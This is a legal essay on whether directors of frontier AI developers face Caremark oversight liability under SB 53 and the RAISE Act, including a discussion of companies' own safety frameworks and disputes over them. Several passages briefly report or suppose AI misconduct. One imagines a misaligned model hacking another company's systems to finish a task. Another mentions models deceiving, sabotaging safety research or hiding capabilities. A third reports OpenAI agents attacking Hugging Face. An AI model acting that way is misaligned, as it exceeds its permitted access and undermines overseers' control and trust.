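Glasscock left two questions open. He wrote that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability "based solely on failure to monitor business risk", but that he could envision "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad-faith conduct led to such liability. He was also unsure whether a crime by outsiders could ever be connected closely enough to the board for directors to be liable. The opinion's docket number is 2021-0940-SG, which several commentaries give incorrectly.

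### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

In the Boeing ruling of August 2026, Zurn applied the distinction to a company whose mistakes can kill its customers' passengers. She quoted an earlier ruling about the insurer ProAssurance: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." She held that many of the alleged red flags "spoke to business risk, not legal risk", including reports about an inexperienced workforce and about defective parts that needed repair. She treated the production schedule as a business decision too, because the plaintiffs did not claim that it broke any law. The danger to life did not make any of this a compliance matter.

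The AI developer's directors would cite that passage, but Zurn did not need the distinction to dismiss the case. Some of the reports did concern compliance, such as those about workers who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. That part of the claim failed as well, because the same reports described management's efforts to fix the problem. Zurn also did not resolve the question that Glasscock had left open, and she quoted his remark about an extreme hypothetical without disagreeing with it.

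Other recent dismissals fit the same pattern. *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* concerned failed investments. According to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026), the Court of Chancery described oversight in that case as a matter of internal compliance, not of detecting misconduct by third parties, even when the company has heavy financial exposure to them. A suit over Corcept Therapeutics, a drug company, failed in July 2025 because the complaint did not identify red flags that should have alerted the directors to an illegal scheme.

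The claims that survived involved alleged breaches of law. At Regions Bank, the former deputy general counsel had written to the board in November 2019 that the bank's overdraft practices violated federal regulations, according to the National Law Review. In the Teligent case, the judge dismissed the red-flag claims against the directors but let the plaintiff pursue the claim that they had never set up adequate reporting and compliance systems (Sidley, 2026).

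Cohen & Gresser's *Delaware Chancery Court Sends A Clear Message* (2026) describes the eXp World Holdings ruling as holding that oversight failures over sexual misconduct can support a Caremark claim. No specialized regulator had to be involved, so a plaintiff evidently does not need an equivalent of the aviation or drug rules. But sexual assault is illegal everywhere, and workplace harassment often is. The ruling therefore does more to widen the range of relevant laws than to weaken the requirement that a claim involve one.

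### How firm the distinction is

Despite these dismissals, the definition of bad faith does not require a broken law. In *Bingle*, the Delaware Court of Chancery used the definition from an earlier case about the Walt Disney Company. Directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue some purpose other than the company's interests, intend to break positive law, or intentionally fail to act when they know they have a duty to. Only the second of these requires a law that the directors meant to break. Glasscock then considered whether the SolarWinds directors had ignored a known duty concerning cybersecurity, assuming for the sake of argument that they had one.

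A stockholder could therefore argue that directors can act in bad faith about a danger that no statute addresses. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that some use of AI could be Glasscock's extreme hypothetical because the harm might be so large. I don't think the size of the harm is enough. Glasscock was imagining "bad faith actions of directors", so the directors' behavior has to be extreme as well, and a conscientious board would not be liable just because its company's model could help kill thousands of people.

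A real example might need a board that learns its model is helping someone make a nerve agent, cancels its next meeting to keep the subject out of the minutes, and does not shut the model down. The directors in the running example heard a warning and moved to the next item, which is bad but easier to explain innocently. If they had asked about the safeguards, discussed the answer and then approved the release, they would look much more like Boeing's directors.

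The Safra Center also treats SolarWinds as authority that a risk can be mission-critical without arising from positive law. Glasscock did call cybersecurity mission-critical for online service providers, but he expressly declined to say what that meant for oversight liability, so the case doesn't support holding directors liable on that basis.

Stanford Law School concludes from SolarWinds that a company's general counsel should present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a compliance and safety obligation instead of a business risk. That may well make directors more careful, and it could also supply evidence that they knew they had a duty. But the wording of a board paper cannot create a legal requirement, and Glasscock asked what the law required, not how the directors had described the subject. Stanford's stronger point is that SB 53 bases the duty of covered developers on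 statutory compliance. That is correct, but it leaves open how much of the risk the statute makes a compliance matter.

Glasscock's doubt about outsiders' crimes applies differently to misuse and misalignment. Extremists who use a model to make a nerve agent are outside criminals, like the SolarWinds hackers, so the directors could say that the developer was not the perpetrator. The comparison is imperfect because the hackers had to break into SolarWinds' systems, while the extremists would only have to use the developer's product. If a misaligned model breaks into another company's computers to finish a task, there may be no outside criminal. The developer's own system would have done the damage, and its directors would find it awkward to call the company the victim. They could still say that running the model was a lawful business risk, unless some law forbade what happened.

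### Bainbridge and his critics

Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law professor at UCLA, defended the limit on oversight liability in *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009). Enterprise risk management is a company's overall process for identifying threats to its business and deciding how to respond. Bainbridge accepted that failures of risk management and legal compliance are alike in some ways, since both can result from poor internal systems. But he argued that a company cannot separate managing risks from taking them. A bank that decides how much to hedge its loans, for example, is also deciding how much risk to run for profit. Courts that punish directors for managing risk badly will therefore end up punishing them for business decisions that lost money.

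Directors have discretion over how much business risk a company takes, but they cannot choose to break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. An AI company's board can legitimately release a model with an error rate of 2 percent instead of spending another year reducing it to 1 percent, but it cannot decide to file only half of the incident reports the law requires.

Soon afterwards, Eric Pan, another legal scholar, argued instead that the duty to monitor should cover business risk. He reasoned that shareholders can lose as much from an unmonitored danger as from an unmonitored crime, and that monitoring is a large part of a board's job.

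The bad-faith requirement also weakens Bainbridge's objection. A judge can ask whether anyone ever told the board about a danger without deciding how much danger the company should have accepted. If no director of an AI developer had ever asked whether its models could help make weapons, the judge would not need an opinion on the right level of biological or chemical risk. This answer works less well for a claim that directors ignored warnings, because the judge must then decide whether the warning was so clear that failing to act showed bad faith, which is hard to do without some view of how serious the risk was and what a reasonable response would have been.

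Another possible objection is that Bainbridge's argument suits banks better than AI developers, because people killed by a nerve agent never agreed to share the risk in return for a profit. Their lack of consent is a strong reason for safety regulation but a weaker one for a Caremark claim, which recovers the company's loss and pays the victims nothing. A developer's stockholders might favor more risk than the public would, since they keep the gains and can lose no more than they invested.

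Delaware courts have mostly reached the results Bainbridge wanted, without adopting an absolute rule. The AI directors therefore have a strong business-risk defense if the board considered the danger and made a choice, and a weaker one if it deliberately avoided learning about the danger. The defense applies only to the extent that the danger is a business risk, and the statutes may have partly changed that. Glasscock said efforts to prevent crime were a matter for the board "absent statutory or regulatory obligations".

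### Whether the statutes command only documents

The directors' best evidence on this point is legislative history. New York removed a ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk, and California enacted SB 53 after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill. Courts are generally reluctant to read back into a statute words that the legislature considered and discarded, a principle the US Supreme Court relied on in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca*, a 1987 asylum case. If a stockholder could recover damages because directors approved an unreasonably dangerous release, Delaware company law would impose much the same rule that New York removed.

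This is a good argument against the safety-risk reading, at least when the stockholder relies on these statutes alone, but it is weaker support for the documents-only reading. Removing a maximum level of risk did not limit the remaining duties to documents. Both statutes require a large developer to "implement" its framework and "comply with" it, as well as to write and publish it.

A developer can fail to comply with its framework even if the framework was honest when published. For example, it might sincerely promise outside tests, then abandon them six months later under commercial pressure. The directors' lawyers might argue that "comply with" only makes sure the framework is honest, so a developer that skips promised tests has published a misleading document and committed a disclosure violation. But both statutes list false statements and noncompliance with the framework as separate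 grounds for a penalty, which would be odd if they were the same thing.

So the lawyers are right that the statutes set no general level of safety, but their conclusion depends on the claim that the statutes require only documents, which is inaccurate.

### A law that does only require disclosure

An earlier California law fits the documents-only reading much better. The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010, in force since 2012, applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in annual worldwide gross receipts. They must disclose on their websites what they do to eradicate slavery and human trafficking from their direct supply chains.

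The disclosure covers five subjects: checking supply chains for these risks, auditing suppliers, requiring direct suppliers to certify that their materials comply with the law, holding staff and contractors to internal standards, and training. The company must state "to what extent, if any" it does each of these. A clothing retailer can therefore comply by disclosing that it does not audit suppliers or provide training. The attorney general's only remedy under the act is a court order, which can require the retailer to publish the disclosure but not to audit its suppliers.

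Suppose that journalists then find forced labor in a factory that supplies the retailer, and the retailer's shares collapse. A stockholder could not claim that the directors had ignored a violation of the Supply Chains Act, because the act allows a company to do nothing about forced labor as long as it says so. The documents-only reading would be correct for that act. In *Barber v. Nestlé* (2015), a federal judge in California likewise rejected a consumer suit demanding that Nestlé disclose on its cat food packaging the likelihood that forced labor had produced some of the ingredients. He reasoned that the legislature had decided what companies must disclose, and he would not use consumer law to add to it.

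SB 53 and the RAISE Act differ from the Supply Chains Act in ways that matter to directors. They require a developer to describe how it approaches or handles each topic, without the Supply Chains Act's qualifier "if any", and they define the framework as protocols for managing the risk. A very thin framework might still comply. The larger difference is that the AI laws penalize a developer for not following its framework. A retailer that discloses an audit program and later abandons it may have to correct its website and could face claims under other laws, but the Supply Chains Act does not require it to resume the audits.

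The comparison also shows that the documents-only reading, even where it is correct, limits directors' exposure only under the disclosure law. Federal customs law bars imports made with forced labor. If the retailer's directors keep importing after learning that their suppliers use forced labor, they have a compliance problem regardless of what the California act requires. Similarly, an AI developer's directors might be right that their exposure under SB 53 stops at the documents and still face a claim based on another law the company broke.

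### The unfiled reports in *Stone v. Ritter*

The case that gave Delaware its current oversight test was about unfiled reports. In 2004, AmSouth, a bank based in Alabama, paid $40 million in fines and $10 million in civil penalties because its employees had not filed suspicious-transaction reports required by federal anti-money-laundering law. Two men had used accounts at an AmSouth branch in Tennessee to run a Ponzi scheme, and the branch sent investors their monthly payments until the money ran out.

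AmSouth's stockholders sued the directors over the $50 million. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because the bank had a compliance officer, departments responsible for the reports and a system for informing the board, and the plaintiffs conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. The system's costly failure was not evidence that the directors had acted in bad faith.

Directors of AI companies can take some comfort from this. Congress requires such reports to catch criminals, just as legislators require AI incident reports because they fear catastrophes. Yet the court examined how the directors had overseen the bank's compliance with its reporting duties, not whether they should have protected the investors from the fraud. A law can aim to prevent a harm without making every failure to prevent it a violation.

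*Stone* also shows that reporting failures can be expensive. If an AI developer's board knew that staff were not reporting critical safety incidents and did nothing, it could not dismiss the missing reports as a technicality, because failing to file a report can violate positive law just as running an unsafe factory can. The penalty would probably be smaller than AmSouth's, at least for a single violation.

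Directors can't rely on *Stone* for a rule that only the reports count. Federal law also required AmSouth to have an anti-money-laundering program, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. A bank that filed every report on time but let the rest of its program lapse would still have broken the law, and directors who knew about the lapse and ignored it could have faced an oversight claim.

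## The duty to follow a self-written framework

Federal law specified what AmSouth's anti-money-laundering program had to contain, whereas an AI developer chooses what to promise on the ten topics in its framework. The state then enforces those promises. Under the own-framework reading, directors are therefore exposed to liability if they knowingly let the company abandon a safety step that its framework promises, even if every document is accurate and on time.

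Companies were making such promises before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published safety policies in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the frameworks are an existing "industry best practice", but not every developer's reporting is consistent and sufficient. The legislature responded by making the practice compulsory, but left most of the content to the companies.

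### How a promise becomes a legal duty

In the nerve-agent example, the developer's framework might have promised a test that never took place. The promise would become a problem for the directors in stages:

1. The developer writes in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for help with chemical weapons before release.
2. SB 53 requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish that framework. The RAISE Act will impose the same duty once it takes effect.
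3. Staff fall behind schedule and release a model without the outside test.
4. The developer has now failed to comply with its own framework, which both statutes list as a ground for a civil penalty.
5. The directors learn about the missing test and do nothing.

At the fifth stage, the company has broken positive law and the directors know it, so a stockholder can begin to build an ignored-warnings claim. If the directors themselves had ordered staff to skip the test, knowing the framework required it, the stockholder could bring a *Massey* claim instead.

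The developer chose to use outside testing, and the state made that choice binding without any official deciding that the testing was necessary. Voluntary standards, such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework, can become legally binding in the same way. A developer that promises in its own framework to follow a procedure from the federal one has to follow it.

Developers must also "implement" their frameworks. That word does not appear among the grounds for a penalty, but a legal duty can exist without its own penalty. A developer that promises outside testing but never sets aside money or staff for it has arguably broken the law before it releases anything. An early warning to the board about the missing budget could then count as a warning about illegality as well as poor planning.

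Some promises may concern the board itself. The ninth topic on the statutory list, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is internal governance "to ensure implementation of these processes". A developer might therefore promise that its safety team will report to the directors every quarter. If those reports never arrive and no director asks for them, the company has broken its framework, and a stockholder has useful evidence for a no-system claim.

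### Which document the law enforces

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance document for SB 53 in addition to an older, better-known safety policy. A promise in the older policy may not be enforceable under the statute.

In December 2025, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53". The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, would remain voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary meaning and leaves the statutory definition to "separate compliance frameworks".

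OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California law. The announcement, OpenAI (2026), describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach and says it includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The companies probably have the better argument that their older safety policies are not part of their SB 53 frameworks, at least where the compliance document is complete without them. The statute requires a developer to publish "a" framework and does not require it to put every safety protocol into that document. A stockholder could object that a company should not be able to choose which of its safety promises count as its framework. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, and the older policies seem to fit the definition whatever their titles.

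The separation is weaker if one document relies on the other. OpenAI describes its Governance Framework as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. If the Governance Framework commits the company to using the Preparedness Framework's thresholds in release decisions, ignoring those thresholds would violate both frameworks.

European commitments can become commitments to California in a similar way. OpenAI's Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes a measure in that code under which developers base their decisions to proceed on whether systemic risks "are deemed acceptable". SB 53 has no such requirement, but a developer that repeats the European commitment in its California framework may have promised California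 that it will make that decision every time.

### How firmly the wording binds

Directors' exposure depends heavily on how the promise is worded. Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the policies in force in November 2025, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (22 September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (14 July) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (20 August). The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that those three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks by July 2026. The 2025 texts still show the range of wording, but a court would apply the text in force at the time of the alleged breach.

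**Fixed conditions** bind most firmly. One criterion for deployment in xAI's August 2025 framework was that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries about dangerous subjects. Anyone with the test results can see whether a model passed. If xAI's directors had seen a rate of one in ten in a board presentation and the company had released the model unchanged, they would have struggled to claim that they didn't recognize a breach.

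Many conditions that look fixed depend on how someone classifies the model. Under Meta's July 2025 framework, the company would not release a model in its high-risk tier, or keep developing one in its critical tier, until it had reduced the risk. Those consequences were definite, but Meta decided which tier a model belonged in, partly by judging how much the model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. A stockholder would need evidence that the company had ignored the consequence of its own classification or had classified the model dishonestly.

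**Process promises** commit a company to taking a step, whatever the step reveals. Anthropic makes many in its July 2026 policy, including a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, and quarterly updates to the board on suspected noncompliance. The board must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar dangers.

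Process promises help a plaintiff who has only formal board materials, because a missed meeting or an absent report leaves a gap in the records. They do little to reduce the danger. A company can hold every review on schedule, learn that its model gives expert help with nerve agents, and still release the model without breaking a process promise.

**Promises that depend on judgment** leave the company more discretion. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed the release of a model that had reached a danger threshold only if a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's policy gives its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment".

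If the right people considered the evidence and honestly found it adequate, the company kept its promise, even if they were badly wrong. To find otherwise, a judge would have to decide how much risk the company should have accepted, which Chandler refused to do in *Citigroup*. When a framework uses a word like "adequate", much of the danger effectively remains a business risk, even though the law requires the company to follow the framework. The stockholder would have to show that nobody made the determination, or that the people who signed it did not believe it.

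Exceptions can release a company from a promise when it most wants to break it. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development and deployment if it leads its competitors with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

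Under another clause in Anthropic's policy, the company will either keep its practices in line with what its risk reports describe "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If a company put that wording into its statutory framework, it could lawfully abandon a described safeguard as long as it reported the change.

Most real clauses combine several of these features. Anthropic sets a fixed minimum by promising that its protections against chemical and biological weapons will stay "equally or more robust", but allows the specifics to change. Experts could disagree about whether a replacement filter was as robust as the old one, but not about whether having no filtering at all was. How much the wording protects directors therefore depends on what the company did.

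### Changing the promise

A developer can usually remove a promise from its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. The state does not have to approve the change. The statute also does not define a good justification, so it might be enough for the developer to say that its competitors have stopped doing what it promised.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how large a change a company can make on its own authority. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research institute GovAI, the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model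 only if its capabilities were far enough from the next threshold, or if the stronger safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had been done.

Anthropic (2026) dropped the pause pledge in version 3.0, announced on 24 February. Its main reason was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also turned several stricter commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to keep hostile governments from stealing model weights.

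Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because since its second version the policy had contained a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. They also note that the revision lowered none of the safeguards already in use. They first reacted negatively but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. According to Anthropic (2026), a running history of the policy, the company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

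By Anthropic's account of its documents, the 30-day rule did not apply to this revision because the policy was voluntary. The company published the new text and its reasons anyway. SB 53 would have required little more even if the pause pledge had been in the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic had written in December that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". That is accurate, in that the law makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly but still allows a company to do so openly.

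For directors, it matters whether the developer amends its framework before or after it releases a model. The developer in the nerve-agent example would have complied with its framework if it had removed the promise of outside testing and published the change on Monday, then released the untested model on Tuesday. Had it released the model on Monday and removed the promise on Tuesday, it would have broken the law for a day, and nothing in SB 53 suggests that a later amendment cures an earlier breach.

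SB 53 doesn't clearly settle which version of a framework binds a developer during the 30 days it has to publish a change. A developer accused of skipping a test might reply that management had changed the framework privately before the release and still had three weeks to publish the new text. The attorney general could answer that the law requires compliance with the published framework, so the old version binds until the new one appears. It would be odd if a company could escape a public promise by announcing afterwards that it had already withdrawn it. Minutes recording the change before the release would help the directors, but an undated draft would not.

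Anthropic's voluntary policy avoids the gap because the company must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. The board must also approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. A similar rule in a statutory framework would make changes harder to backdate and make it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know what the company had promised.

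### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken its framework under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, or system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". The company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was applying the classification as a precaution.

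The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the classification required. The accusation rested on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the clause at issue calls for special protection when a model poses high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to reduce misalignment risk by stopping a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities, but OpenAI's classification concerned the damage that a skilled hacking tool might do.

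OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures.

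Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the relevant autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

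The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding or penalty suit over the release is known, so the accusation remains unproven.

If the attorney general sued, he would have to prove that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's statutory framework in February, even though it is the obvious candidate for that period and both sides argued as though its wording mattered legally. OpenAI did not expressly designate the Governance Framework as its statutory framework until late May.

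The system card also raises the question of whether OpenAI amended its framework. If the card only explained what the clause had always meant, no amendment was needed. But if it added the condition about autonomy, the change was arguably material, and SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification. A company that clarifies its promises in documents about individual models may therefore have to argue that a clarification excuses missing safeguards without amending the framework.

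OpenAI's directors would face less legal risk than the company. Even if OpenAI misread the clause, its board would not obviously have acted in bad faith by relying on its safety experts' view of an unclear promise. Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. The 2024 TransUnion decision also helps them. The company and a federal regulator disagreed about compliance with a consent order, and the court dismissed the claim after reviewing board records that showed efforts to comply.

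Directors would have more trouble if management had told them before the release that the clause applied and the safeguards were not ready. A public accusation does not prove a violation, but a board that hears about a disputed clause and never asks anyone to resolve it will find it harder to claim surprise if the same dispute recurs.

A similar dispute arose in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of critical cybersecurity capability. He said that at that level the framework requires safeguards "that need to be implemented before development can continue". The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, agreed that a plain reading of the framework supported this. The accusation was potentially more serious than the one in February, because a company that breaks such a condition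 has to stop work as well as add a safeguard.

OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The planned rewrite of its safety rules could clarify the company's obligations from then on, but it could not change what the framework had required in July.

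### Promised standards in other industries

Outside the AI industry, plaintiffs have brought oversight claims over standards that companies had partly written for themselves. The most useful example is *In re Clovis Oncology*, which the Court of Chancery decided in 2019. Clovis was a small drug company with no products on the market, and its prospects depended largely on rociletinib, an experimental lung cancer drug.

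The protocol for the drug's clinical trial adopted a widely used standard for measuring whether tumors had shrunk. According to the complaint, that standard allowed Clovis to count only confirmed responses, those in which a later scan showed that the improvement had lasted. Management also counted unconfirmed responses and reported a response rate of about 60 percent. When Clovis disclosed in November 2015 that the confirmed rate was much lower, its shares lost about 70 percent of their value.

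The plaintiffs alleged that the directors had ignored board reports showing what management was doing. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights let this claim proceed. He treated the protocol and the related drug regulations as mission-critical, meaning central to the company's survival, and thought that directors had to oversee compliance with them more rigorously than they oversee ordinary business risk.

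A stockholder in an AI company would stress that Clovis had designed its own trial. No statute specified how a trial of rociletinib should count shrinking tumors, but federal rules make a trial's sponsor responsible for seeing that investigators follow the protocol. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to comply with the framework it has written.

The directors could distinguish *Clovis* on two grounds. First, the Food and Drug Administration receives a trial protocol in advance and can stop the trial, and an ethics board must normally approve significant changes before they take effect. Nobody outside an AI developer has to approve its framework or amendments. Second, Clovis also gave investors misleading results, so the case involved more than a departure from a protocol. *Clovis* supports treating a self-designed procedure as a compliance matter when regulation requires the company to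 follow it. It doesn't establish that every broken promise in a safety document is serious enough for a *Caremark* claim, and Slights ruled only on whether the complaint could proceed.

The Meta privacy suit concerned a legal order that left much of the detail to the company. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook, as Meta was then called, to maintain a comprehensive privacy program. Facebook had to identify privacy risks, design controls for them and get an independent assessment every two years. Stockholders later alleged that the directors had knowingly let the company violate the order. In one case, the company had let an outside app collect data on up to 87 million users, which reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle with the commission.

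Vice Chancellor Travis Laster allowed the stockholders' claims to proceed in 2023. Trial opened before Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day, later disclosing the amount as $190 million. The case shows that such a claim can reach trial and produce a large settlement. It does not show that the claim would have won, because McCormick never ruled on whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

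The order was stricter than SB 53. It required a privacy program "reasonably designed" to address the risks, so Facebook could have violated it by faithfully following an inadequate program. Facebook also could not loosen the order by publishing a new version with an explanation, whereas an AI developer's directors can do something close to that with a framework, as long as they act before the company breaks it.

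The two suits suggest that a Delaware judge would readily treat a broken framework promise as a compliance matter, even though the company wrote the standard itself, because positive law requires the company to follow it. It would be harder to prove that the directors knew about the breach and consciously ignored it.

### Whether the reading rewards weak frameworks

One objection to the own-framework reading is that it exposes more careful developers to greater legal risk. If one developer promises outside tests and a fixed limit on dangerous answers, while another promises only to "consider appropriate evaluations", a plaintiff could more easily prove that the first had broken its promises. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its framework as vague as the second's.

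There are signs of this pressure, but no proof that it explains what companies have done. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that the leading frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their most ambitious policies separate from the documents they designate for SB 53, but both give other reasons for this, such as the need to cover statutory definitions and different legal systems.

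Binding promises may also discourage developers from being candid about danger. Williams and Freund report that under its voluntary policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Legal penalties would strengthen that incentive. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk without definitive evidence, and the classification led directly to the accusation that it had broken the law, so another developer might wait for definitive evidence before classifying a model that way.

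The ten mandatory topics limit how empty a framework can be. A document that promises only to consider appropriate evaluations covers almost none of them, and it should be even harder to defend in New York, where the wording is stricter.

The statutory definition adds only a little. A plan to do nothing would arguably fail it, because protocols have to "mitigate" catastrophic risks, but the statute does not specify how much they must reduce those risks. Even a filter that blocks only a tenth of dangerous requests mitigates the risk. Johnston made much the same complaint to Nolan when he described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

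This reply therefore answers the concern about empty frameworks, but not the concern about weak ones. A developer can cover all ten topics, promise modest safeguards and keep every promise, leaving its directors with very little exposure on this reading.

The fact that weak promises escape enforcement is a reason to want a better statute, but it doesn't change how courts should read the current one. Legislators in both states considered rules on how safe a model must be, but instead enacted a duty to follow a framework the company writes itself. If a court refused to enforce the stronger promises because weak ones escape, the public would have neither safety rules nor an enforceable duty to follow the framework.

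The bad-faith requirement also makes an ambitious framework less risky for directors than the objection implies. A developer that promises demanding tests, tries to carry them out and falls short may owe the state a penalty, but its directors face a serious oversight claim only if they knew about the failure and consciously let it continue. A board that cannot keep a promise can delay the release until the work is done, or publicly change the promise and explain why.

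## The argument that the safety risk itself is covered

If the developer in the nerve-agent example made only modest promises and kept them, a stockholder who sues its directors after sixty deaths will fail under either of the narrower readings. The stockholder needs the safety-risk reading, under which the board's duty covers the catastrophic risk itself.

A stockholder making this argument would start with two lawsuits over deadly products. The stockholder would argue that in both, Delaware courts expected the board to oversee the danger to customers, and that meeting the regulator's requirements did not excuse a failure to do so. The stockholder would add that catastrophic risk is as important for a frontier AI developer as contamination is for a food company. On this view, it is a mission-critical risk that courts expect the board itself to monitor, and legislators have now regulated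 it. If all of that is right, directors can't defend themselves by showing that the company followed the statutes' formalities.

### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In early 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three customers. The company recalled everything it sold and closed its plants for months. According to Mondaq, it survived only with rescue financing that heavily diluted the existing stockholders.

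One of those stockholders sued. According to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for receiving regular food-safety reports, and that its minutes recorded no discussion of the company's repeated positive tests for listeria.

The directors replied that Blue Bell complied with federal and state food regulations, had sanitation manuals, and used outside testers and auditors, and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because it thought the stockholder was really complaining that the company's system had worked badly, which is not enough for a *Caremark* claim.

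The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2019. In a passage that JD Supra quotes, the court accepted that Blue Bell had "nominally complied with FDA regulations" but saw no process by which anyone was expected to tell the board about food safety. Chief Justice Leo Strine, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that such routine regulations do not usually concern the board. A plant can pass inspections while the directors know nothing about what goes on there, so the inspections were not evidence that the directors had tried to find out.

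Trying would have met what the court called *Caremark*'s "bottom-line requirement" (quoted in Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera*, 2019). The suit later settled for $60 million, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, bringing the total deaths to 346. In both crashes, software called MCAS forced the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

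According to the stockholders' complaint, as summarized in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), Boeing's board had almost no way of hearing about such a fault. No committee was responsible for airplane safety. Employees' safety complaints went to an internal review group that had no link to the directors. When the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, three people present recalled that no director asked what its larger engines would mean for safety. A former director said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

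The directors did receive monthly business summaries, reports on production and presentations on workplace safety. A week after the Lion Air crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent them a half-page email that called the fleet safe and did not mention MCAS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years. After a newspaper reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system, Muilenburg told the board that the article was "categorically false".

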